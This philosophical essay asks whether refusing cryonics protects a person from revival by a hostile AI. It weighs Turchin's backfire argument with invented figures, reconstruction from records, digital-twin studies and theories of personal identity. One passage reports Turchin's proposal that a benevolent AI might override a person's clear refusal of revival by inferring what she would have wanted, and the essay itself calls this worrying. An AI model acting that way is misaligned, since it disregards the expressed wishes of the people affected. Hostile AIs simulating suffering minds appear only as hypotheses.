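One forum user said that avoiding cryonics for fear of a bad revival is a textbook case of loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Another complaint was that talk of opening Pandora's box sets off catastrophic thoughts, which make people even less willing to think about cryonics.

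Loss aversion may well explain some refusals. The reader of *You Only Live Twice* who would decline over even a small chance of a horrible future called their own caution illogical. One way to check for the bias is to imagine that someone has already arranged and paid for your preservation. If you would keep that arrangement but would never have made it yourself, you are probably reacting to the starting point more than to the possible outcomes. In *Why am I not signed up for cryonics?*, Muehlhauser imagines a free service, which shows that cost and hassle are not his only reasons for refusing but does not quite rule out loss aversion.

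The diagnosis of bias begs the question by assuming that the loss and the gain are the same size. If a trap situation is worse than a good second life is good ($T > G$), then giving it more weight is accurate. Many people think that severe suffering with no escape is worse than any ordinary happiness is good. They may be wrong, but calling their view a bias does not show that they are. Muehlhauser said only that he minds death less, and a trap more, than some other people do. A critic could equally attribute the wish for preservation to an excessive fear of death, and that would not show that preservation was a bad bet either.

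## The claim that refusal backfires

Alexey Turchin, co-author of the survey of revival methods, thinks that refusing preservation out of fear of a hostile AI raises a person's chances of being revived by one. In a 2019 paper that shares its title with Yudkowsky's essay, *You Only Live Twice*, he argues that a benevolent AI would respect a person's wish not to come back, while a hostile one would ignore it. Anyone who revived her after she refused would therefore not care what she wanted.

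Turchin considers a person who declines preservation and also objects to anyone rebuilding her from her records. He expects a benevolent AI to make some effort to respect that objection. For example, if it simulated the history of this century, it could replace her with a character with no inner life wherever she appeared in other people's lives.

### A million invented futures

This example uses invented numbers, not estimates, to keep the arithmetic easy. A woman dies a natural death in each of 1,000,000 equally likely futures. If she is willing to come back, 900 of them contain a benign revival and 100 contain a hostile one. If she refuses, the benign revivers leave her alone in all 900. The hostile ones ignore her wishes, but an ordinary burial leaves them no preserved brain. The example assumes that this stops at most half of them, and that the rest can revive her from her records.

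| | She accepts revival | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Futures with a benign revival | 900 | 0 |
| Futures with a hostile revival | 100 | 50 |
| Futures with no revival | 999,000 | 999,950 |
| Chance of hostile revival | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| Hostile share of all revivals | 10% | 100% |

Turchin is right about the last row, since every remaining revival is hostile. But her chance of a hostile revival has halved. The 50 remaining revivals depend on records she has already left, so dying sooner would not prevent any of them, and she would lose the rest of her life.

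The same thing happens with other numbers. With $g$ and $h$ as before for the chances of a good and a bad revival if she accepts, let $k$ be the proportion of hostile revivals that refusal prevents. Refusal changes the absolute chance of hostile revival from $h$ to $(1-k)h$. It changes the conditional chance, meaning the chance that a revival is hostile given that one happens, from

$$\frac{h}{g+h} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{(1-k)h}{(1-k)h} = 1.$$

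The conditional chance becomes 100% whenever $k$ is less than 1. It would be the same whether refusal prevented one of the 100 hostile revivals or 99 of them, so it doesn't measure how much protection she has gained.

The absolute chance could rise only if refusing attracted hostile revivers who would otherwise have left her alone, and Turchin gives no reason to expect that. At worst $k$ is zero, for example because a hostile AI recreates every possible mind, and her chance stays at 0.01%. At the other extreme, one forum user pointed out that many people think revival without a preserved brain is impossible. If they are right, refusal prevents every revival, and the conditional chance is undefined.

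### Which number should guide the choice?

A badly designed email filter has the same effect. Suppose 900 genuine messages and 100 fraudulent ones arrive, and the filter deletes all the genuine ones and half the fraudulent ones. Everything left in the inbox is fraudulent, but the owner has 50 fraudulent messages to deal with instead of 100. The filter is still bad, because it deleted the genuine messages.

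Refusal has the same drawback in the invented example, where it gives up 18 benign revivals for every hostile one it prevents. That is a serious objection to refusing, whether or not refusal makes hostile revival more likely. The chance that the reviver is hostile, given that revival happens, would matter to someone who had already woken up and wanted to know who had revived her. Someone still deciding also has to count the futures in which refusing means that nobody revives her.

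A forum user replied to Turchin by testing his reasoning on a different case. Suppose someone faces ten very bad minutes, after which their experience ends, and can add ten trillion years that are very slightly less bad. Adding the years improves the average, because almost all of the time is then slightly better than the ten minutes, but it is obviously a much worse fate. Averaging over time does not show how much suffering there is, just as dividing by the number of revivals does not show how many of them are hostile. The case is only a test of averaging and does not resemble real life, in which bad periods can end and better ones can follow.

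Turchin answered with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Branches carry different weights, and writers call a person's share of that weight their measure. More generally, measure is the share of all possible or actual futures in which something happens to a person. In a later post, *If I care about measure, choices have additional burden*, he estimates that constant branching should cut everyone's measure by 20 orders of magnitude every second, yet nobody considers this when making decisions. He thinks that if such a huge fall doesn't matter, total measure doesn't matter either, and a person should consider only the proportions among the futures in which she exists.

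But a commenter on that post replied that branching happens whatever she decides. If it divides the measure of every future by the same enormous number, refusal still halves the measure of hostile revival. Another forum user pointed out that she doesn't have to regard the split as a loss, because she can count all the later branches as her own future, and their measures add up to what she had before. It is also doubtful that the world splits permanently at every microscopic event, since quantum computers rely on branches that still interfere with one another.

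Turchin accepts that the constant splitting can be set aside, and puts more weight on choices that people make more or less at random, such as which job advertisement to click on. If quantum chance determines the choice, the person splits into perhaps ten future selves with different careers, each with about a tenth of the measure. This splitting does depend on what people do, but it isn't a loss if the ten careers are about equally good, because the total measure stays the same. Refusal is different because it replaces futures that contain a revival with futures that do not.

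Turchin also argues that caring about total measure has absurd results. In *Forever and Again* (2018), he imagines two women whose memories differ only in the colour of their first cup. If both forget the colour, they have the same mind, and on his reckoning each has doubled her measure. People could then increase their share of reality by forgetting things. The absurdity comes from letting each woman count the other as extra existence of her own. There are two women both before and after the forgetting, so someone who adds up what happens in every future finds no gain.

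Turchin's way of counting also leads to quantum immortality, the idea that nobody should ever expect to experience their own death. If many-worlds is true, then for any dangerous event there is some branch in which the person survives. Since nobody experiences being dead, supporters such as the physicist Max Tegmark conclude that they should expect to find themselves in a surviving branch. The main objection is that the branches in which the person dies are just as real and still count. In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, the philosopher Papineau considers an event that a person has a 50% chance of surviving. He argues that a survivor can be certain of having survived, but that it is a mistake to apply that certainty to the time before the event, when the chance of death was 50%. O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, defends the idea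 by distinguishing what will happen from where a person should expect to find herself, and thinks that nothing objective settles which of these a purely self-interested person should care about. Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, dispute many-worlds itself, arguing that it cannot account for the probabilities that quantum theory predicts. None of this gives anyone a reason to risk their life, and Turchin, who takes quantum immortality seriously, calls it one of the strongest arguments against suicide.

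Papineau's objection also applies to the backfire argument. The figure of 100% comes from dropping the 999,950 futures in which nobody revives the woman and rescaling the rest. *Why quantum immortality is false* (2009) makes the related point that removing a person from some branches adds nothing to the others, which would have existed anyway. Likewise, the 50 hostile revivals that remain after a refusal were already among the original 100.

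O'Brien's defence does not help Turchin much here. It allows a person to leave out futures in which she has no experiences, but someone who refuses revival because she fears a trap situation prefers those futures to the trap. That preference is her whole reason for refusing, so she can't use a method that leaves those futures out to judge whether refusing achieves what she wants.

### Would a benevolent AI take a refusal literally?

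The backfire argument also depends on benign revivers obeying the refusal, and Turchin doubts that they should. In *You Only Live Twice* he suggests that an AI should work out what the person would have wanted had she known that refusing leaves only hostile revivers. It might decide that she objected only to a bad revival, and bring her back. He also expects some branches to contain AIs with different ethics that are more willing to revive people. If so, refusal does not remove all 900 benign revivals, and the hostile share stays below 100%. An AI that overrides a clear refusal because it thinks it knows better is worrying, but Turchin cannot assume that benign AIs will obey refusals strictly while also proposing that they interpret them generously.

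Most of the supposed backfire comes from the objection to being rebuilt, which is separate from the burial. Suppose the woman declines preservation but does not object to being rebuilt, and half of the benign revivers and half of the hostile ones could work from records. That leaves 450 benign revivals and 50 hostile ones. Her chance of a hostile revival is 0.005%, the same as with a complete refusal, but the hostile share of revivals is back to 10%. The objection ruled out the other 450 benign revivals and gave her no protection, because only people who respected her wishes would have obeyed it. Someone who fears only a hostile revival could write an objection to that alone.

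### Rescue by copying

Turchin also uses measure to make a more hopeful argument. In *Back to the Future*, he proposes that benevolent AIs could rescue people from hostile ones without ever reaching them. He starts from what a person should believe when she might be any one of several identical copies. If 100 copies of her are in 100 boxes, 99 red on the outside and one green, each copy should be 99% confident that her box is red, because she can't see its colour.

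Now suppose that a hostile AI is making someone suffer in a simulation. Somewhere else, with no contact between the two, a benevolent AI creates 1,000 minds that have all her memories up to that moment but whose suffering has stopped. If a copy counts as the same person, each of them continues her life as truly as the mind the hostile AI runs next. She then has 1,001 possible next moments, and the chance that hers is a safe one is

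$$\frac{1000}{1001} \approx 0.999.$$

The benevolent AI gives the rescued copies good lives and repeats the process for as long as the hostile one continues. Even with only one copy at each step, her chance of still being in the original simulation after ten steps would be $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. The benevolent AI would not know which minds were suffering, so it would have to do this for every mind that might be suffering. Turchin imagines AIs in many universes sharing this enormous task, with each choosing part of it at random.

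In an earlier version, from the forum post *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, the AI began by copying the moment of suffering. One commenter replied that a method of preventing suffering has probably gone wrong if it involves simulating huge numbers of people who suffer. Turchin agreed and changed the plan so that the AI copies only the next moment, when relief has come.

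Other commenters were not persuaded, because the hostile AI's simulation continues unchanged. One said that if they were suffering, it would be no comfort that people who had once been just like them were now happy. Whether such a copy is the same person is a separate and difficult question. But the rescue lowers the share of the person's next moments that are bad without reducing the number of bad moments, so anyone who rejects the backfire argument because absolute numbers matter should not take much comfort from the rescue either.

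The plan also requires every possible mind to exist somewhere and a person to reason as if she were picked at random from all her copies. Turchin points out that the fear of hostile revival relies on some of the same ideas. For example, if a copy is not the same person, a hostile AI cannot bring anyone back by copying them. But the plan also requires benevolent AIs to have far more resources than hostile ones. Turchin assumes that hostile AIs are very rare, the result of unlikely mistakes such as a reversed sign in an AI's goals, but he acknowledges that the benevolent AIs might lose.

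The chance of rescue may also depend on more than the number of copies. If the copies are in different quantum branches, the number in each branch has to be multiplied by that branch's measure. A thousand copies in a branch with a thousandth of the hostile branch's measure would only match the hostile AI's single copy, giving the person a 50% chance of rescue. Nobody knows how to compare measure between a brain and a computer, or between two computers that use different amounts of energy. Turchin hopes that a superintelligence would work this out.

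Counting copies also leads to a puzzle that Yudkowsky calls the anthropic trilemma, which Miller and Turchin discuss in *Quantum Immortality*. Suppose a lottery winner is briefly copied many times, and the copies then merge back into one person. If more copies make an experience more likely, almost anyone could expect to win by buying a ticket and arranging the copying. Yudkowsky's possible answers include accepting that people could control their luck this way and giving up the idea that anyone can expect to be a particular person tomorrow. Turchin admits that his rescue works only if the lottery trick does.

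## Can a person be made unrecoverable?

In the example of the million futures, an ordinary burial stopped half of the hostile revivals, a figure chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. The real share depends on how much an AI could work out about a person from whatever survives them. Burial probably prevents nearly every exact reconstruction, but it does little to stop an AI from building a rough imitation from old messages.

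### Information-theoretic death

Most definitions of death contain the word "irreversible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* gives as examples the irreversible end of the organism's integrated functioning and the irreversible loss of personhood. But doctors can reverse more conditions as medicine improves, so a patient who was beyond help in 1920 might be saved today.

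Ralph Merkle wanted a definition that would not shift in this way. *Information-Theoretic Death*, a page on his website, counts a person as dead once the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could recover them, even in principle. Merkle compares a dying person to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The computer stops working, but the magnetic pattern on its disk survives, so with enough effort someone could restore the machine and its memory. He points to evidence that synapses, the connections between nerve cells, remain identifiable for several hours after the heart stops, which means a person can be legally dead for hours before they meet his definition.

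Merkle starts from the claim that a mind is a particular working brain. A brain is a physical object, and the Bekenstein bound implies that a finite number of bits can describe any physical object of limited size and energy. So a complete description of each person exists, and the person is recoverable for as long as someone could infer enough of it. Anyone who believes that a mind is more than a physical pattern will reject Merkle's starting claim.

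"In principle" depends on what physics allows. Merkle accepts that some kinds of time travel, if possible, would reverse even information-theoretic death. Turchin and Chernyakov list time travel among their methods, along with reading information directly from the past. Both would require new physics, and no decision a person made about their own body would affect them. Turchin and Chernyakov also point out a more practical gap in the definition, which covers what someone could extract from the remains of a brain, although information about a person also exists outside the brain.

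### Four routes to recovery

Turchin and Chernyakov rank the routes by how many assumptions each requires about minds and future technology. Cryonics requires the fewest, so they give it the best chance of working. Rebuilding a person from records comes next, and they regard everything else as more hypothetical. Sorting the routes by how much information has to survive gives much the same order.

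| Route to recovery | What has to survive | What refusing preservation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing or scanning a preserved brain | Most of the brain's fine structure | Removes the route |
| Building a model from records and DNA | Messages, recordings, other people's memories | Almost nothing |
| Simulating history to fit the records | Records of the period, mostly about other people | Nothing |
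| Generating every possible mind | Nothing | Nothing |

Refusal has the least effect on recovery methods that require the least from the person, which are also the methods least likely to produce that particular person.

### A preserved brain

Preservation can keep much of the brain's structure. In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described a method in which they chemically fixed rabbit and pig brains, slowly added a compound that prevents ice from forming, and stored the brains at −135 °C. McIntyre later said that the method maintained all the synaptic connections in a whole brain. Merkle thinks information-theoretic death would be unlikely in someone preserved this way.

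Preserving the brain's structure is easier than reading a memory from it. The Cryonics Society reported that neuroscientists gave a median estimate of 40% that memories would persist, but memories could persist without anyone being able to decode them. The society's summary does not give the number of respondents or the wording of the question, so the figure is best taken as a sign that the matter is unsettled.

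Reviving someone as software would also require brain emulation, running a working model of the whole brain on a computer. The usual test case is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Scientists have had a map of their connections for decades, and a worm researcher writing in MIT Technology Review argued that if any brain could be uploaded, this one should be. Hayworth called this misleading in *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*. He said the worm is hard to simulate because not enough is known about how its types of neuron and synapse behave, and that advocates of uploading expect to learn this from decades of separate experiments.

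Hayworth's reply is a fair defence of emulation as a long-term possibility, but it also means that a preserved brain is not enough by itself. A superintelligence might do those experiments quickly, but emulation would then probably have to wait until one exists. In an exchange in *All of AndyMcKenzie's Comments + Replies*, Matthew Barnett expects AI to surpass humans at almost any cognitive task before anyone can simulate a human brain.

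In the same collection, McKenzie asks why a hostile AI would upload only people in storage and not people who are alive. The user Frank_R replied that a war might leave brain banks intact when uploading the living was impossible, but that an AI trying to upload everyone would probably find better ways to do it. Preserved people are therefore somewhat more exposed than others in a few scenarios. Choosing an ordinary burial over preservation, after a natural death at any age, removes that extra exposure.

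### Records and DNA

*Digital Immortality* (Turchin, 2018) treats rebuilding a person from traces as an inverse problem, in which an AI works backwards from what someone did to the mind that did it. The traces include social media posts, relatives' memories, security camera footage and DNA. In one version, which Turchin describes in *You Only Live Twice*, the AI starts with a general model of a human mind, adds the known memories and adjusts the model until it behaves like the original. Turchin expects this to produce a rough model, something like a very advanced chatbot. DNA would help with inherited traits, but it cannot supply what a person learned or lived through, since identical twins have almost the same DNA and different memories.

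Researchers can already test a weak form of this on living people. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes two early studies with encouraging results. In one, researchers interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. The model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own earlier answers. The other study built "digital twins" of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins scored 72% on average for closeness to their humans' answers. This was 88% of the people's own score when they answered the questions again, so the people must have scored about 82%.

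Neither figure shows how much the model captured about the individual, because many answers are easy to guess. Peng and colleagues therefore invited people from the second study back for 19 new studies, in which 1,784 people took part. These studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers used the same kind of score, which is 1 minus the gap between a twin's answer and its human's, as a fraction of the scale's range. A twin that chose 6 on a scale of 1 to 7 when its human chose 5 scored $1 - 1/6 \approx 0.83$. They also measured the correlation between the twins' and humans' answers across people, which shows whether the twins differed from one another in the same way as their humans did.

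| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model plus 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model plus over 500 personal answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the twins' apparent knowledge of individuals was knowledge of people in general. Using a person's 500 answers did not improve the twins' accuracy by a statistically significant amount over using facts such as age, income and political party. The answers did improve the correlation, so they contained some information about the individual, but Peng and colleagues compare a correlation of this size to the one between height and intelligence.

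More material improves some aspects of a reconstruction but not others. *InterviewSim* (2026) used public interviews with 1,000 people, about 11 hours each. A model trained further on these interviews picked up how people talk but was less reliable on the facts than a model that could consult the interviews. A reconstruction could therefore sound convincing to a friend while getting facts about the person's life wrong.

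A harder test would use someone who knew the person well. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes scoring a copy by how often a judge can tell it from the original:

$$\text{score} = 1 - |2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1|.$$

The copy scores 1 if the judge is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, and 0.5 if the judge is right three times out of four. The same copy's score would depend on whether the judge is a stranger or a spouse, and on whether the judge has ten minutes or ten months. Brunet finds that existing evidence comes almost entirely from short tests of whether a system seems human and from questionnaires.

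All of these results come from early systems that had hours of material. A superintelligence might have a lifetime of messages, and it would infer more from the same records than any current model. Refusing preservation or dying early would not prevent this, because the records would remain.

### Simulating history to fit the records

Turchin thinks an AI could do better by reconstructing everyone together. It would gather all the surviving data about the past and run a simulation of human history, steering it to match known events. Homer, for example, would have to write the *Iliad*. When each simulated person died, the AI would save the state of their mind.

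This approach is attractive because one piece of evidence gives information about many minds. If the AI learns that a town had a tower, it can infer that everyone there knew about it and that somebody built it. Turchin estimates that the whole project would need no more than one solar system's resources. Where no traces of a person remain, he proposes that the AI fill the gap at random or use a character with no inner life.

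A person cannot opt out of a simulation like this by refusing preservation, or even by leaving few records, because their neighbours and colleagues left records too. Objecting would help only if the AI cared about the objection. But many different histories would fit the same evidence. Turchin gives the example of someone lying awake with toothache, deciding whether to pay for an implant. If no record of the decision survives, the AI has to simulate the night in full or choose an outcome at random. Even a full simulation would give the right answer only if the simulated person already matched the real one. Turchin accepts that the uncertainty grows exponentially further back in time.

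### How much the records leave open

Small gaps add up quickly. If an AI has reconstructed everything about someone except 100 unrelated yes-or-no facts, with either answer equally likely for each, its chance of guessing them all correctly is $2^{-100}$, or about 1 in $10^{30}$.

Turchin supposes that a complete simulated mind takes up about $10^{15}$ bytes, and gives the chance that a random string matches a particular person as $2^{-10^{15}}$. That exponent would be right for $10^{15}$ bits. A byte is eight bits, so the chance is

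$$2^{-8 \times 10^{15}} \approx 10^{-2.4 \times 10^{15}}.$$

This number has about 2.4 quadrillion zeros after the decimal point. The correction makes the exponent eight times larger, which strengthens Turchin's view that the chance is negligible.

Records improve the odds by ruling out candidates. In Turchin's example, Bob wants to bring back his dead friend John Smith, and only the name has to be right. Random symbols would spell the name less than once in $10^{30}$ attempts. If Bob chooses only from human names, the odds are about 1 in $10^{10}$. If he remembers that his friend was either John Smith or John Simpson, they are 1 in 2.

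A mind contains far more than a name. If it takes $N$ bits to specify a person and the records settle $R$ of them, the chance of filling in the rest correctly is $2^{-(N-R)}$. The longest diary ever written, according to Turchin, belonged to a man who made an entry every five minutes for decades. It has 35 million words and takes up 180 megabytes. Even if every bit of it settled one bit of his mind, which is far too generous, it would settle 1.44 billion bits and leave

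$$N - R = 7{,}999{,}998{,}560{,}000{,}000$$

out of 8,000,000,000,000,000. The diary would rule out an astronomical number of candidates and still cover less than a five-millionth of the mind.

This calculation requires a perfect match, which is stricter than necessary, since people forget things every night and wake up as themselves. Turchin's strict test allows a copy to differ from the original by as much as a person changes in one night's sleep, which he puts at roughly 0.1% of their personal data. If any 0.1% of the bits could be wrong, the exponent would fall only from $8 \times 10^{15}$ to about $7.9 \times 10^{15}$. His milder test allows for the loss of a year's experiences, perhaps more than half of a person's memories. If half the bits didn't matter, the exponent would halve, and the chance would still be negligible.

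The figure of $10^{15}$ bytes could also be much too high, because human brains have so much in common. Suppose one gigabyte captures everything that distinguishes one person from another. The diary might then determine 18% of it, but the chance of guessing the remaining 6.56 billion bits would still be about 1 in $10^{2{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. A person with a long life full of records is therefore no less safe from an exact match than a person with a short one.

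A more intelligent AI could work out more facts from their connections to others and would have to guess fewer, but it could not recover a detail that left no trace. It could quickly construct a complete and believable mind that fitted every record, but it would have no way to tell whether the parts it invented were right. The arithmetic can't determine how many of those details could be wrong before the result was a different person, because that is a question about personal identity.

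### Could an AI simulate everyone?

An AI that created every possible mind would not need to guess. In March 2022 McKenzie argued that preservation does not seem to add to s-risks, because a malevolent AI could simulate possible human minds whether or not the people with those minds had chosen preservation. On this view, refusing preservation would not protect anyone.

McKenzie's argument holds for the total amount of suffering, since an AI that wanted victims could invent them, but not for a person asking about their own future. An AI that created only a sample of the possible minds would have essentially no chance of including any particular person. It would be certain to include them only if it created every possible mind.

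No computer that anyone has seriously proposed could do that. Turchin and Chernyakov cite an estimate of $10^{50}$ operations a second for a computer that uses the energy of the whole solar system. They expect at least 20 more orders of magnitude from a computer the size of a galaxy, and another 20 from one the size of the visible universe, which gives $10^{90}$. Running that for $10^{18}$ seconds, more than twice the present age of the universe, would bring the total to $10^{108}$. Round this up to $10^{120}$ and suppose, very generously, that creating a mind takes one operation. Since

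$$2^{398} < 10^{120} < 2^{399},$$

the computer could work through every string of 398 bits, which is slightly less than 50 bytes. That is enough for one short sentence of text. Each further byte would multiply the work by 256, and even the low estimate for a mind was a billion bytes.

A commenter in the forum thread *Recreational Cryonics* reached the same conclusion without doing the arithmetic, saying that working through all beings up to human complexity seemed implausible even for an AI. Another forum user objected to Turchin that people's traits come from the lives they lived, so a generator that picked traits independently would mostly produce people with inconsistent memories and skills they had never practised. To restrict the search to realistic human minds, the AI would have to simulate their histories as well, which would offset some of the benefit of a smaller search.

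Turchin agrees that one universe lacks the computing power, so he relies on Paul Almond's suggestion of using a quantum device to generate a random mind. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, every possible result occurs in some branch, so each branch has to run only one mind. This would make everybody recoverable whatever they did, but the chance of producing a particular person in any given branch would be just as tiny as before. Turchin writes that we could ignore copies with such a small measure if we weight outcomes by it. The other way around the computing limit is Tipler's infinitely powerful computer at the end of time, but this requires a universe that eventually collapses, and ours is expanding.

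If either idea were right, nobody could make themselves unrecoverable, and neither burial nor an earlier death would make any difference.

### Present rules on AI recreations of the dead

Rough imitations already exist. In 2016 Eugenia Kuyda built a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died in an accident. A few years later, Chinese companies were selling talking avatars, made from a single photograph, for as little as ¥20 (about $3). *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) found that the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, does not cover the data of the dead, and that there are few clear prohibitions on feeding someone else's messages into such a system.

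Other rules cover parts of the problem. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) lists the EU AI Act's transparency duties for some synthetic content and Chinese rules that require labels on AI-generated media. One California law covers digital replicas of dead people in certain expressive works, and another restricts some contracts for replicas. None of these laws was written to cover everything involved when a company runs a simulation of a dead person that talks to their family for years.

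Shi and DiFranzo also examined the public documents of 93 products, of which 53 concerned dead people, 17 concerned dead pets, and the rest were general tools that could imitate a person. Information about consent or authority was thin for 82 of the 93, as was information about how to object. For 77, it was hard to find out how to delete or export the data. They looked only at what companies publish, and some products may have better safeguards than their websites suggest. Even so, someone who did not want to be recreated would often struggle to find out how to get that wish respected.

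Better rules could fix much of this for ordinary companies, because courts can act against their managers and bank accounts. A hostile AI beyond human control would have no reason to obey those rules. A law-abiding AI would probably respect a person's refusal anyway, so the rules would mostly restrain the revivers people have least reason to fear.

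## Would a reconstruction be the same person?

Suppose Clara dies and has an ordinary burial. Long afterwards, a hostile AI builds a simulation of her from her messages, recordings of her and other people's memories. The simulation is conscious, believes that it is Clara, and suffers. This is bad for whoever is suffering, but it gives Clara a self-interested reason to worry only if that person is her, or is connected to her in some way that matters as much.

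The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes an operation in which surgeons will put your brain into someone else's head. The person who wakes up will be in terrible pain unless one of you pays a large sum in advance. If you are both entirely selfish, it seems that whoever will wake up should pay. Muehlhauser had a similar fear of waking in a terrible future, but he can't wake there if the person who wakes is somebody else.

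Close resemblance would not show that a reconstruction is the same person. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, while a ball that he paints red looks different but is the same ball. Turchin calls likeness between minds "informational identity", and uses "observer identity" for whether a copy of me will be me. An accurate reconstruction of Clara would have informational identity with her, but her fear is about observer identity.

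### Four views of one simulation

On the bodily view, a person lasts as long as a particular living body or brain. In the version Parfit considers better, enough of the brain must remain the brain of a living person. The simulation of Clara contains none of her brain, so on this view it is somebody else, however accurate it is. Some Christians have insisted on burial for a similar reason, believing that after cremation even God could create only a replica. Others thought God could gather the original matter and reassemble it, much as Fedorov hoped people would do for their ancestors.

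On the psychological view, a person continues through links such as memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. Most of these links fade over a lifetime, so Parfit relies on overlapping chains, in which at least half the usual number of links hold from each day to the next. Such a chain makes someone the same person after fifty years, even if she has forgotten most of what happened at the start.

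The links also need the right kind of cause, and defenders of the psychological view disagree about which causes count. Parfit imagines a climber who falls and loses consciousness just after his companion shouts something. The companion later tells him what the words were, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing them. He did hear them, but his impression comes from what his companion told him, so it isn't a memory. The simulation's memories of Clara's life would have a similar origin, since the AI would have pieced them together from diaries and photographs. Anyone who requires the normal cause, a continuing brain, will conclude that the simulation is not Clara.

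A wider version of the psychological view accepts any reliable cause of psychological continuity, so a person could survive as a reconstruction from an exact brain scan. A reconstruction from records would be much less likely to qualify, because whatever the AI invented to fill the gaps would have no causal link to Clara.

Parfit's own view is that identity is not what matters. One argument for this starts from a case in which surgeons transplant the two halves of Clara's brain into two different heads, and both people wake up with her memories and character. If either half alone would have been enough for her to survive, each of them has an equal claim to be her. But if Clara ($c$) were the same person as both Lefty ($l$) and Righty ($r$), then

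$$c = l \text{ and } c = r \implies l = r,$$

and Lefty and Righty are clearly two people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common solution, on which a person survives only if she has a single successor. It has a strange consequence for hostile revival. An AI that ran one perfect simulation of Clara would bring her back, but if it ran two, neither would be her. It is hard to see why she should find the extra copy reassuring.

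Parfit (1993) again concludes from such cases that identity cannot be what matters in survival, because her relation to each of the two people would contain everything that matters. He notes that this argument works even for someone who thinks, as the philosopher Peter Unger does, that survival of enough of the brain is what matters. So a person can accept the argument and still not fear for herself when she thinks about a simulation. Parfit goes further and argues that being replaced by an exact replica is about as good as ordinary survival. If so, an exact replica's suffering should concern Clara about as much as her own. A rough imitation would have fewer links to her, so she would have less self-interested reason to care about its suffering.

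Turchin thinks a close enough copy is the original. In *Back to the Future*, he counts any moment of experience that remembers the present one as the next moment of a person's life, even if nothing physical connects the two. Under his milder standard for closeness, he also asks whether friends would recognise the copy, and whether the original would recognise herself if she could look at its mind from the inside. Clara's simulation might pass if the AI had enough material.

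Turchin reaches this view by elimination, arguing that either an immaterial soul exists or a copy equals the original. This leaves out the bodily view, which requires no soul and still denies that Clara's simulation is Clara. He also goes too far in saying that hostile revival is possible only if copies count as the original, because a repaired brain is not a copy. Elsewhere, Turchin and Chernyakov allow that identity might depend on something other than information, such as a soul or an unbroken physical process. If whatever it depends on could outlast the body, burial might not make a person unrecoverable.

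Asking the simulation whether it is Clara would not help, because it could sincerely believe that it is and have no way to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a machine makes a perfect duplicate of whoever steps into it. The original and the duplicate wake up in identical boxes with the same apparent memories, and each believes that they are the original.

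### How philosophers divide

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, is the latest in its series and covers the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. One question was about Parfit's teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a traveller's body while recording the state of every cell, then builds an exact copy on Mars from new matter. Another was about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation. The figures show how many of those who answered accepted or leaned towards each view.

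| Case | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, with new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

More philosophers favoured a psychological view of identity (43.7%) than thought a person would survive either procedure. Some of them presumably think that psychological links have to run through a continuing brain. Neither question covers Clara's case, in which the AI has only records. Fewer philosophers would probably have said that a person survives as a copy made from so much less information.

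Wang (2026) argues that a person cannot survive by being uploaded. If the upload has no consciousness, its continuation is meaningless. If it is conscious, the consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me". If the argument is right, people who hope to live on as software will be disappointed, but anyone who fears being uploaded by a hostile AI has less reason to worry.

Only 23% of the invited philosophers completed the survey, and a majority can be wrong. Still, expert opinion is so divided that nobody has good grounds to be certain that a copy would or would not be them.

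### Williams's two stories

People who lost their memories might still be the ones who suffered after a revival. Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, gives the classic reason to doubt that memory loss would protect them. He describes a single experiment in two ways, and the two descriptions support opposite answers about whether the person who suffers is the original person.

In one description, two people, A and B, enter a machine. Afterwards A's body has B's memories and character, and B's body has A's. Before they go in, the experimenter says that one of the people who come out will receive $100,000 and the other will suffer severe pain, and asks A and B to choose on purely selfish grounds who gets which. Suppose A asks for the money to go to the person with B's body, but the experimenter gives that person the pain. That person remembers choosing as A and complains that this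 is what he wanted to avoid. Williams adds that A might hope the experiment will cure his anxiety, because he expects to stay in his own body while the anxiety moves to B's. Afterwards, the person with B's body would report that he still had it. This suggests that people go where their memories and character go.

The other description is told from A's point of view. Someone who has him in his power says that he will suffer severe pain tomorrow. A is frightened. He then learns that something else will happen to him first, and Williams considers six versions of it:

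1. A loses all his memories.
2. He loses his memories, and his character changes too.
3. His character changes, and he gains false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. The new character and memories match those of a real person, B.
5. They match because someone has copied the information from B's brain, leaving B as he was.
6. The same happens to A, and B also receives A's character and memories.

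Williams finds no point at which A should stop being afraid. Amnesia does not make pain hurt less, and false memories seem to be one more thing to dread. Whether those memories match a real person does not affect what A will feel. Versions 5 and 6 differ only in what happens to B, so nothing changes for A. Yet version 6 is the experiment from the first description, in which A seemed to move to B's body and escape the pain in his own.

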